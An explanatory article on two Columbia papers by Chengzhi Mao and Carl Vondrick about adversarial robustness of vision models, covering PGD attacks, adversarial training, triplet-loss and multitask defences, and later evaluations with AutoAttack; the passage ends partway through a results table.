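# Chengzhi Mao and Carl Vondrick on metric and multitask learning for adversarial robustness

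## Adversarial attacks and how defences are tested

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to give correct answers when someone has altered its input to make it fail. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, because changes too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Two papers from Columbia University proposed ways to make vision models harder to fool. In *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Mao, Zhong and colleagues added a training penalty that pulls altered images towards others of their own class and pushes them away from other classes. In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Mao, Gupta and colleagues argued that networks are fragile partly because researchers train them on too few tasks. The apparent benefit of either method depends heavily on the strength of the attacks used to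 test it.

Chengzhi Mao is first author of both papers. Carl Vondrick is fourth of five authors on the 2019 paper and last of seven on the 2020 paper, and Junfeng Yang and Baishakhi Ray are on both. Authors in this field are usually listed in order of decreasing contribution, often with the adviser last, according to Vondrick's CV, *Carl Vondrick* (2024). Vondrick and Yang jointly advised Mao, who was then a PhD student. Vondrick became an assistant professor at Columbia in July 2018, and Ray joined the same department as an assistant professor that year, according to Columbia University's *Baishakhi Ray Wins Most Impactful Paper At ICSME ’23*. Mao is now an assistant professor at Rutgers University, after posts at Google, the research institute Mila and McGill University, according to Mao's home page, *Chengzhi Mao*. Vondrick is an associate professor at Columbia and a researcher at Apple,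 according to Vondrick's home page, *Carl Vondrick*. Columbia lists Yang as a professor on its page *Junfeng Yang* and Ray as an associate professor on its page *Baishakhi Ray*.

### What the attacker may do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Comparing two models requires a shared limit on the size of the change. This is usually a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the most the attacker may change any one pixel value. Mathematically, it limits the L∞ norm of the change. A colour image stores three numbers per pixel, each from 0 to 255. With ε = 8/255, the attacker can change all of these numbers at once, each by up to 8 in either direction. Most of the experiments below used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its images are 32 by 32 pixels, so the attacker has 3,072 numbers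 to adjust.

The budget has to be small for the test to be meaningful. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey. The per-pixel limit is also a convenience, and a real attacker need not respect it, as Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) concede in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Setting a budget lets researchers compare models by their robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget.

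In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the weights. Some researchers let a black-box attacker send images to the model and read its scores, but Kannan and colleagues do not. An attacker with no access at all can still build adversarial examples on a substitute network, and these may also fool the target model. Mądry and colleagues compared these attacks on one CIFAR-10 model with a budget of 8/255. The model classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 50.0% under a seven-step white-box attack. Accuracy was 64.2% when the attacker built the examples on an independently trained copy of the model, and 86.0% when the attacker used a copy with ordinary training. White-box results are therefore the ones to look at first.

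Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must make it predict a particular wrong class. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so a defence that withstands only those is weaker than one that also withstands untargeted attacks.

### Projected gradient descent, one step at a time

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Ordinary training works out how the loss (a number that measures how wrong the model is) would change with each weight, and adjusts the weights to lower it. PGD works out how the loss would change with each pixel value, and adjusts the pixels to raise it. One step is

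x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns any value that has left the budget to its edge.

For example, PGD might attack three pixels with original values of 100, 150 and 200, using a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. It starts at a random point within the budget, such as 107, 147 and 200. If the gradient there is +0.30, −0.02 and +0.001, PGD uses only the signs, so the values move up 2, down 2 and up 2, to 109, 145 and 202. The first value is now 9 above its original, which exceeds the budget, so PGD projects it back to 108. The next step starts from 108, 145 and 202 with a new gradient.

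The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of the full size ε. It reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model to 56.1%. Seven steps of PGD reduced the same model's accuracy to 50.0%, and twenty steps reduced it to 45.8%. An attacker can also restart from other random points and count the attack as successful if any run fools the model. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, going from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts lowered a single model's accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%.

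### Adversarial training

Adversarial training turns the attack into a source of training data. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for a perturbation within the budget and E for the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the perturbation that increases the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation by finding weights that keep the average loss low even under that perturbation. In practice, one runs PGD on each batch of images and takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed images instead of the originals. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, justifies computing the training gradient at the worst perturbation. Its conditions do not strictly hold for these networks,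 and PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, since each attack step requires another pass back through the network, and it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Small networks trained adversarially sometimes predicted the same class for every image.

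If PGD solved the inner problem exactly, a low loss would guarantee robustness to the allowed perturbations, but it only approximates the solution. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This is decent evidence about the networks they examined, but it does not carry over to networks trained differently, which include most proposed defences.

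### Weak attacks and masked gradients

Any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may succeed on images where the first one failed. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) argue that the papers proposing many defences report upper bounds that might be arbitrarily loose. An attack with too few steps, too few restarts or a badly chosen step size can produce a loose bound.

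A worse problem is gradient masking, in which a model looks robust only because its gradients mislead the attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on some form of masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets set in the original papers. Adversarial training remained effective, with 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

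Athalye and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. When a defence cleaned up the image with an operation that has no usable gradient, they ran the operation as normal but computed the gradient as though it had left the image unchanged. For defences that added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They also listed signs of gradient masking, such as one-step attacks beating attacks with many steps, black-box attacks beating white-box ones, or random guessing finding adversarial examples where PGD finds none. Masking is also suspected if a larger perturbation budget doesn't make the attack more successful, or if an attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails.

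### The case of adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing was the strongest baseline in the 2019 Columbia paper. Kannan and colleagues, then at Google Brain, published it in March 2018. Logits are the raw scores that a classifier assigns to the classes before it converts them into probabilities. Adversarial training teaches a network to give an image and its altered version the same label, but it doesn't teach the network that the two are more alike than any other pair from that class. Logit pairing also penalizes the distance between the two images' logits. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under targeted white-box attacks with a budget of 16/255, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone. Their attacks took at most ten steps.

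By July 2018, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye had reduced the defence's accuracy under attack to 0.6%, as they reported in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They raised the number of PGD steps from the released code's default of 20 to 100, which already lowered accuracy substantially, and then to as many as 1,000. Their attack produced the chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. Plots of the loss around test images showed a bumpier surface than an ordinary network's, so PGD needed more steps but still succeeded.

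That result is not conclusive, for two reasons. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged it but told Engstrom and colleagues that the original figures came from different models, which they had not released. The model under attack had also been trained on unaltered images with the pairing penalty, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining pairing with adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues tested that combination as well, with a budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Their weaker attack used 10 steps and one start, and their stronger one used 400 steps, a larger step size and 100 starts. The attacks on Tiny ImageNet were targeted.

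| Model in Mosbach and colleagues | Weaker PGD | Stronger PGD |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tiny ImageNet, released logit-pairing model | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training with logit pairing | 25.4% | 16.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training with logit pairing | 19.0% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, half-adversarial batches | 18.6% | 7.3% |
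| CIFAR-10, half-adversarial batches with logit pairing | 21.8% | 10.5% |

On CIFAR-10, logit pairing's three-point lead over full adversarial training became a small deficit. It kept a lead of about three points when batches were half altered and half unaltered images, the mixture Kannan and colleagues favoured. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining lead came from real robustness or from more distortion of the loss surface. A related method from Kannan and colleagues' paper, which needs less computation and only penalises large logits, did much worse. On MNIST, with a budget of 76.5/255, its accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 5.0% when the attack used more and larger steps and 10,000 restarts.

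Mao and colleagues knew of both critiques in 2019 and wrote that logit pairing has a distorted loss. They kept it as a baseline and followed the advice of Engstrom and colleagues to use untargeted attacks. Logit pairing's lead over adversarial training also shrinks in their CIFAR-10 results. Under 20-step PGD with one start, logit pairing scored 48.50% and adversarial training 45.72%. With 20 starts, the scores were 45.98% and 45.21%, which makes logit pairing only a slightly stronger baseline than plain adversarial training.

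### AutoAttack

Most defences will never be tested properly if each new one needs an expert to tune the attack. Croce and Hein (2020) tried to remove the tuning in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with settings chosen in advance, and it became the standard test for image classifiers.

Two of the four use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget, to cross the permitted region quickly, and adds some momentum from the previous step. At checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it resumes from the best point found. In a run of 100 steps, the first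 checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, and later ones are closer together.

The four attacks are:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, the usual training loss, with 100 steps and no extra restarts.
- Auto-PGD on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which also uses gradients and aims at nine wrong classes, but looks for the smallest change that produces an error instead of the highest loss within the budget.
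- Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and reads only the model's scores, up to 5,000 times per image.

The second loss is there because cross-entropy can fail on very confident models. Suppose the three highest logits are 10, 6 and 2, with the correct class on top. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the model's prediction, but the probability of the correct class then rounds to 1 and the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow. The basic form of the ratio loss divides the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, with a minus sign. In this example it equals −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. In Croce and Hein's tests, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy lowered one CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only from 81.30% on unaltered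 images to 79.67%, while the four attacks together lowered it to 40.22%.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. An attacker needs only one attack to succeed, and two attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images. Another CIFAR-10 model in the same evaluation shows why an average would be useless. FAB had no effect on it, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%. Accuracy against all four attacks together was 18.50%, compared with the 52.4% reported in the original paper. Square Attack, a black-box attack, had been more effective than every white-box one, which is among the symptoms that Athalye and colleagues listed. Across 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower figure than the original paper for all but one, and for 13 the difference exceeded ten points. The 2019 triplet-loss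 model's figure fell a little.

AutoAttack is a fixed test rather than an adaptive attack. Apart from a variant for randomised models, Croce and Hein used the same settings for every defence, and they called the result a "minimal test". A lower score under AutoAttack shows that an earlier figure was too high, but an unchanged score does not prove that the figure is accurate, because someone who studies the defence may still find a better attack. In the one case among the 49 where AutoAttack did not lower the reported score, the original authors had already reached 52.81% with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, compared with AutoAttack's 52.84%. AutoAttack also works on the scores of a single classifier, so networks that label every pixel or estimate depth, as those in the 2020 paper do, need attacks made for multitask models.

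## The 2019 paper on triplet loss and its later tests

A classifier turns each image into a vector of numbers, called the latent representation, from which its output layer computes the class scores. After ordinary training, images of one class have similar vectors and form a cluster. To see where attacked images end up, Mao and colleagues ran the PGD attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of deer and plotted the resulting vectors with t-SNE, a method that projects high-dimensional data onto a page and is designed to keep close neighbours together. In an ordinary network, the attacked deer split into separate groups according to the wrong class the network gave them. In another plot, attacked trucks that the network misclassified as birds lay in the middle of the bird cluster. Adversarial training and logit pairing kept some of the attacked trucks out of the cluster, but most still lay among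 the birds.

Because t-SNE distorts distances, Mao and colleagues also measured the effect directly. They divided the average distance between the altered images and the real members of the wrong class by the average distance among those members. A ratio below 1 means the altered images are closer to the wrong class's members, on average, than those members are to each other. In an earlier draft, they reported a ratio of 0.81 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255. Adversarial training raised it to 1.05.

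In comments published by NeurIPS (2019), one reviewer did not find the shift surprising, since attacks search for changes that have this effect. The reviewer is largely right, because the class scores depend only on the latent representation, so an attack can't change the predicted class without shifting that representation. But an attack only has to move the image over the boundary between two classes, and the plots suggest that attacks on an ordinary network move it much further.

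### The loss, term by term

Triplet Loss Adversarial training, or TLA, adds two terms to the loss used in adversarial training:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ · max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + α) + λ₂ · (‖a‖ + ‖p‖ + ‖n‖)

The letters a, p and n stand for the latent representations of three images:

- The anchor, a, is an image that PGD has altered. The cross-entropy term applies to this image.
- The positive, p, is a randomly chosen clean image from the anchor's true class.
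- The negative, n, is a clean image from another class. TLA picks the one closest to the anchor among a sample of training images.

The middle term, the triplet loss, penalises the network unless the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative by at least a margin, α. The last term discourages long vectors. On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues set λ₁ to 2, λ₂ to 0.001 and α to 0.03, and searched 500 images for each negative.

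D is an angular distance:

D(u, v) = 1 − |u · v| / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The fraction is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so their lengths don't matter. Suppose the anchor has a cosine of 0.6 with the positive and 0.8 with the negative. The distances are 0.4 and 0.2, so the altered image is closer to the wrong class. With a margin of 0.05, the triplet loss is 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. If training later brings the cosines to 0.8 and 0.7, the distances become 0.2 and 0.3. The sum is then −0.05, so the loss is zero and this triplet no longer affects the weights.

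The choice of negative matters because of that cut-off. A random image from another class is usually so far from the anchor that it produces no loss, and the network learns nothing from it. Finding the closest one in the whole training set would take a lot of computation, and earlier work on triplet losses had found that very hard negatives slow training. Searching a limited sample is a compromise between these two options.

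TLA runs PGD once per triplet, and the attack raises only the cross-entropy, not the triplet loss. Mao and colleagues explained in the earlier draft that training failed to converge when the attack included the triplet loss. The method adds no parts to the network, so it doesn't slow down the trained model.

Mao and colleagues incorrectly called TLA the first method to use metric learning (training a network to place similar inputs close together) for adversarial robustness in deep networks. Li, Yi and colleagues had posted *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training* in May 2019, which used a triplet loss for adversarial training, also with the altered image as the anchor. Mao and colleagues did not cite it, and their earlier draft does not include the claim to be first.

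The two methods differ in how they choose positives and negatives. Li and colleagues use the anchor's own unaltered image as the positive and take the negative from the class that the network wrongly predicts, without searching for the nearest one. Their tests were also weaker, relying mostly on the one-step fast gradient sign method and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to look for a small change that causes an error. Models they trained on gradient-based attacks had almost no robustness to the Carlini–Wagner attack. The basic idea belongs to Li and colleagues at least as much as to Mao and colleagues, who added the search for near negatives and tested against many-step PGD.

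### Results in 2019

The table gives accuracy under PGD with 20 restarts, except in the column for unaltered images. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet and 76.5/255 on MNIST.

| Method in Mao and colleagues | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adversarial training | 87.14% | 45.21% | 93.87% | 19.25% |
| Logit pairing | 89.79% | 45.98% | 94.93% | 19.76% |
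| TLA, random negatives | 81.02% | 45.55% | 96.73% | 19.81% |
| TLA, clean image as anchor | 86.19% | 49.15% | 95.64% | 20.50% |
| TLA | 86.21% | 50.03% | 96.79% | 20.47% |

On CIFAR-10, TLA was 4.82 points more accurate than adversarial training under attack and about one point less accurate on unaltered images. Most of the gain disappeared with random negatives. The random-negative network scored 49.94% under PGD with a single start, compared with TLA's 51.59%, but additional restarts lowered its accuracy by more than four points. It was also about five points less accurate than TLA on unaltered images, so it may simply have trained badly. On MNIST, random negatives did as well as near ones.

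In the meta-review, also published by NeurIPS (2019), the area chair called TLA a "smart heuristic approach" and asked how the number of candidate negatives affects it. Mao and colleagues added a test of this to the final paper. Accuracy under single-start PGD was 50.71% with 250 candidates, 50.46% with 500, 51.22% with 1,000 and 50.20% with 2,000, while the time per training step rose from 2.3 to 6.0 seconds. They concluded that moderately hard negatives work best, but I would not rely on the peak at 1,000 candidates.

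The main TLA network scored 51.59% and apparently also used 500 candidates, so the scores of two networks with the same settings differed about as much as the scores for the four sizes did.

On Tiny ImageNet, TLA beat logit pairing by 0.71 points, but on unaltered images it scored almost four points below adversarial training. Sampling error alone is about 0.4 points on each figure. For this dataset, Mao and colleagues also produced the TLA model by further training the adversarially trained network, so some of the gain could come from the extra training. In the earlier draft, where they trained every model from scratch, adversarial training scored only 13.33% on the same test and TLA 14.43%. Differences in set-up between the two versions therefore shifted the baseline by about six points, far more than the triplet loss did.

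A second reviewer complained that the experiments used only one kind of network. The final paper has results for two more. A simple fully connected network on MNIST gained 1.75 points over logit pairing under 100-step PGD. A small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 improved only slightly, by 0.06 points over logit pairing and 0.55 over adversarial training.

Mao and colleagues also reported that TLA generalises better to types of attack it was not trained on, with a gain of up to 13.1 points on CIFAR-10. That figure comes from DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary. They ran it for only two steps, which lowered TLA's accuracy only slightly, from 86.21% on unaltered images to 80.8%. Against two ten-step attacks that limit the overall size of the change (its L2 norm), TLA beat the better baseline by 2.5 and 2.3 points.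 Against an attack that changes only a few pixels, it gained 8.2 points on a sample of 1,000 images. TLA was ahead in every case, but the ten-step results are a better guide to the size of its lead.

### Detecting altered images

If TLA keeps altered images at the edge of the wrong cluster, a detector might spot them. Mao and colleagues fitted one Gaussian distribution per class to the latent representations. The detector scores an image by its density under the best-fitting Gaussian and rejects images with low scores. They tested it on 10,000 unaltered and 10,000 altered images, with a perturbation budget of 25/255 for CIFAR-10.

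They reported the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the detector ranks a random altered image as more suspicious than a random unaltered one. Guessing gives 50%. On CIFAR-10, the earlier draft lists 69.60% for TLA, 63.15% for logit pairing and 61.07% for adversarial training. The ordinary, undefended network scored 23.95%, far worse than guessing. For this network, altered images looked more typical of the wrong class than real images did of their own, which fits the plots of trucks among the birds. On MNIST, however, the ordinary network scored 94.83% and TLA 94.94%, so TLA had no real advantage.

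None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector. An adaptive attacker could change the PGD loss to favour images that are both misclassified and typical of the wrong class. This risk was well known by then. Li and colleagues noted that the Carlini–Wagner attack had already bypassed more than ten detection methods. TLA makes ordinary PGD examples somewhat easier to detect on CIFAR-10, but the results don't show that the detector would withstand an attacker who knows about it. Even without such an attacker, an AUC of about 70% is too low for reliable filtering.

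### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein obtained the trained CIFAR-10 network from Mao and colleagues and ran AutoAttack on it. Its robust accuracy fell from the reported 50.03% to 47.41%. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, so TLA's lead shrank from 4.82 points to 3.37. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left TLA at 56.98%, while each of the three gradient-based attacks brought it below 50%. Gradient-based attacks normally lower accuracy more, so these results show no sign of gradient masking. Croce and Hein didn't test a logit-pairing model, so their evaluation doesn't check TLA's lead over that baseline.

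The comparison assumes that both papers used the same baseline, and both report 87.14% accuracy for it on unaltered images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *cifar10 challenge*, released a CIFAR-10 model and kept a public list of attacks on it. One listed attack, 20-step PGD with 10 restarts, reduced the model's accuracy to 45.21%, the same figure that Mao and colleagues report with 20 restarts. But the single-start figures differ, at 47.04% on the list and 45.72% in Mao and colleagues' paper, and Mao and colleagues write that they trained all their CIFAR-10 models with batches of 50 images. The baseline is probably the released model. If so, it differs from the triplet-loss network in more than the loss, because separate groups trained the two networks with different settings.

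A third NeurIPS reviewer thought that two robust baselines were too few. The obvious omission is TRADES, another 2019 method, which penalises differences between a network's predictions for an image and for its altered version. Mao and colleagues called it concurrent work and did not compare against it. Under AutoAttack, TLA was well behind the best methods of 2019. TRADES scored 53.08% on the same network architecture, with a slightly smaller perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 7.9/255).

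In April 2026, TLA was 77th of 99 CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, two places above Mądry and colleagues' model. The top entry scored 73.71%, but it used a much larger network and 300 million synthetic training images. The best entry that used TLA's architecture and no additional or synthetic images scored 58.04%, still more than ten points above TLA.

Two other defences that shape the latent space are near the bottom. ClusTR, which trains a network to form clusters, scored 0.00%. A 2019 method that restricts the hidden space to keep classes apart scored 0.28%, although its original paper had reported 32.32%. Croce and Hein found that Auto-PGD on the ordinary cross-entropy loss alone reduced this second method's score to 8.16%. Well-separated clusters are therefore not enough to make a network robust. RobustBench does not record whether the two failed models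 also had adversarial training, so this comparison cannot show whether TLA stayed robust because of its adversarial examples.

### Better training settings

A larger problem for TLA came from plain adversarial training. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the settings used in dozens of defences and found that the settings varied widely. One of the most important was weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step. The table shows how plain adversarial training performs under AutoAttack on the architecture TLA used.

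| Weight decay in Pang and colleagues | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 52.19% |

Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changes, so a researcher who checked only that would miss the problem. Pang and colleagues list TLA's weight decay as 0.0002. Plain adversarial training with that value already beat TLA's 47.41%, and with the best value it was 4.78 points ahead. Changing the weight decay alone added 3.47 points, about the size of TLA's whole lead over the older baseline.

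Other settings may also have hurt TLA's results. Pang and colleagues recommend batches of 128 images, while TLA used 50. In their tests, reducing the batch size from 128 to 64 without adjusting the learning rate (the size of each training step) lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD by about two points. They also kept the version of each network that did best under attack, because robust accuracy can decline late in training.

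Some of TLA's 3.37-point lead could, however, come from its training schedule instead of the triplet loss. In their appendix, Mao and colleagues describe 55,000 training steps with a cut in the learning rate at step 50,000, so training ended soon after the cut. Pang and colleagues point out that stopping plain adversarial training early can match the gains from almost all the proposed improvements to it. They list the model of Mądry and colleagues as trained for 200 passes through the data without early stopping, and TLA as trained for 80. The TLA appendix gives 55 passes, but both figures are far below 200.

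These results don't rule out a benefit from the triplet loss. Pang and colleagues warn that poor training settings can hide a method's benefit. A fair test would train TLA and plain adversarial training with the same good settings. In their main experiments, Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES and two faster forms of adversarial training, but not TLA.

The TRADES results give some idea of what such a test might find, since TRADES also adds a penalty to the loss. With a weight decay of 0.0002, it led plain adversarial training by 2.22 points under AutoAttack. With 0.0005, both improved and the lead was 1.64 points. Hypersphere embedding, a 2020 method, is more similar to TLA because it also works with the angles between vectors. It scores 53.74% on RobustBench, compared with 53.42% for plain adversarial training with early stopping on the same, larger architecture. If TLA behaves like either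 of these methods, it would beat a well-tuned baseline by between a fraction of a point and two points.

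## The 2020 paper on training with several tasks

A network trained with the triplet loss still had only one task, naming the object in a picture. In the 2020 paper, Mao and colleagues trained a single network on several tasks, such as labeling every pixel of a street scene and estimating how far away everything is. They tested whether it was harder to fool than a network trained for one task.

These networks have one shared encoder and a separate decoder for each task. The encoder turns the image into a latent representation, and each decoder turns that representation into one kind of output. In the largest network, the encoder had 93 layers and each decoder 13. Training minimises a weighted sum of the losses of the M tasks:

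L_all = λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + … + λ_M L_M

Every task's loss adjusts the encoder's weights, so learning one task can change the features that the other tasks use.

A single-task attack raises the loss of one chosen task, while a multitask attack raises the weighted sum of the tasks' losses, so a single perturbation has to damage several outputs. Mao and colleagues point out that an attacker who cares about one output, such as the colour of a traffic light, does better with a single-task attack because the whole perturbation can target that output.

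They also suggested that if an attacker fools one task in a self-driving car, the car can still rely on the other. Later evidence makes this doubtful when the tasks use similar encoders. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) attacked object detectors with a budget of 16/255 and gave the same altered images to separate segmentation models. On a 100-point precision score, one attack lowered a segmentation model with the same type of encoder as the detector from 19.8 to 1.5, and one with a different type from 21.0 to 9.4. Tasks that share a single encoder are probably at least as exposed.

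### Why the gradients partly cancel

The theorem in the 2020 paper uses a measure of vulnerability from *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018). If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, a tiny perturbation δ changes the loss by about g · δ. The perturbation of length ε that raises the loss most points along g and raises it by about ε‖g‖, so a network with a longer gradient is more vulnerable.

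In a multitask attack on M equally weighted tasks, the gradient that matters is the average of the tasks' gradients:

R = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M) / M

Suppose an image has only two pixels, the segmentation gradient is (4, 3) and the depth gradient is (4, −3). Each gradient has length 5, but their average, (4, 0), has length 4 because the components for the second pixel cancel. The attacker can therefore raise the average loss only 80% as fast as the loss of either task alone.

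For the general case, one expands the average squared length of R:

E‖R‖² = (1/M²) · ( Σ E‖gᵢ‖² + 2 Σ E[gᵢ · gⱼ] )

The first sum runs over the M tasks and the second over the M(M − 1)/2 pairs of tasks. If every gradient has the same average squared length σ², and every pair has the same correlation ρ, each term in the second sum equals ρσ². Then

E‖R‖² = σ² · (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M

Taking the square root of this and dividing by σ gives the vulnerability relative to an attack on one task, √((1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M). The two-pixel example fits the formula, with M = 2 and ρ = (16 − 9)/25 = 0.28, which gives √0.64 = 0.8. Mao and colleagues state a more general theorem that allows a different correlation for each pair.

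| Tasks attacked (M) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 0.00 | 0.71 |

With uncorrelated tasks, the factor is 1/√M, which approaches zero as M grows. Mao and colleagues conclude that no adversarial example could fool infinitely many uncorrelated tasks. But with any positive correlation, the factor never falls below √ρ. At ρ = 0.5, four tasks already give most of the possible reduction. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that vision tasks describing the same scene are likely to be correlated, so the 1/√M rate is a best case.

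The reduction also applies to the average loss, not the total. With four uncorrelated tasks, the best multitask attack raises each task's loss half as much as an attack on that task alone would. The total increase in loss over the four tasks is therefore twice that of a single-task attack.

### What the theorem assumes

In practice, the most important assumption is that the tasks' gradients are identically distributed, and so equally long on average. Suppose a second task's gradient is three times as long as the first's and uncorrelated with it. The average of the two is then √(1 + 9)/2 = 1.58 times as long as the first task's gradient, so adding the second task makes the network more vulnerable by this measure. The theorem also weights all tasks equally, whereas many of the experiments gave the added tasks a weight between 0.001 and 0.1.

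Mao and colleagues assume that the gradients average to zero "because the model is converged". But convergence concerns gradients with respect to the weights, and these are gradients with respect to the pixels. The assumption matters little, because the formula still holds if ρ is defined using the average dot product instead of the covariance.

The proof requires a tiny perturbation. For larger ones, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warn that curvature in the loss could matter more than the gradient, although the gradient dominated in their experiments. They also concede that their approach may not explain networks with masked gradients, where the gradient can be small even when the network is easy to fool. The 2020 paper's proof measures perturbations by their L2 norm, while its experiments limit the L∞ norm. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues later examined this gap in *Adversarial Robustness in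 Multi-Task Learning* (2022).

Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem does not cover an attack on a single task. Only that task's gradient matters in such an attack, so the factor is 1 however many other tasks the network has learned. Learning a second task might still shorten the first task's gradient, but the theorem takes gradient lengths as given, so only experiments can show whether it does.

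### Experiments with multitask attacks

The first experiment used a segmentation network that others had already trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel a class such as road or pavement, and Mao and colleagues treated each output pixel as a task. They attacked random subsets of pixels, averaging over 20 samples. As the subsets grew, the gradient became smaller and the network classified more of the attacked pixels correctly. The improvement was fastest for small subsets, whose pixels tend to be far apart and so less correlated, which agrees well with the theorem. But only the attacker's target changed, not the network, so the result cannot show that training on more tasks helps.

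Mao and colleagues next trained networks on one to six tasks from Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes, weighting the tasks equally. The joint gradient became shorter with each added task except depth estimation. They attribute this exception to the large range of depth values, which produces large losses and therefore long gradients. One would expect this failure when the gradients differ in length.

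They report that under multitask attacks, segmentation improved by up to 7 points and errors on other tasks fell by up to 60%, though some of these networks did worse on unaltered images. The attacks were short, with PGD taking 20 steps at the largest budget, 16/255, and five at 4/255.

The gains were smaller on Cityscapes. Segmentation is scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the area where the predicted and true regions for each class overlap by the total area they cover, then averages over classes. A perfect score is 100. A network trained only on segmentation scored 15.75 under attack. Adding depth estimation raised this to 16.01, and also training the network to reproduce its input image, an auto-encoder task, raised it to 16.36. Depth error fell more, from 6.81 for a depth-only network to 5.81 with all three tasks.

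The design of these comparisons favours the multitask networks, because an attacker can use the whole budget on segmentation against a segmentation-only network but has to divide it among the tasks against a three-task network. A gain of 0.61 points is small given that advantage.

### Attacks on one task in Cityscapes

Single-task attacks are a better test of the training method, because the attacker has the same goal against every network. Mao and colleagues gave the main task a weight of 1 and the auxiliary tasks much smaller weights. For segmentation, the auxiliary weight was 0.001. The table shows a smaller network's segmentation scores under an attack budget of 4/255.

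| Attack on segmentation (mIoU) | Segmentation only | With depth | With auto-encoder | With both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 48.58 | 48.61 | 49.61 | 48.19 |
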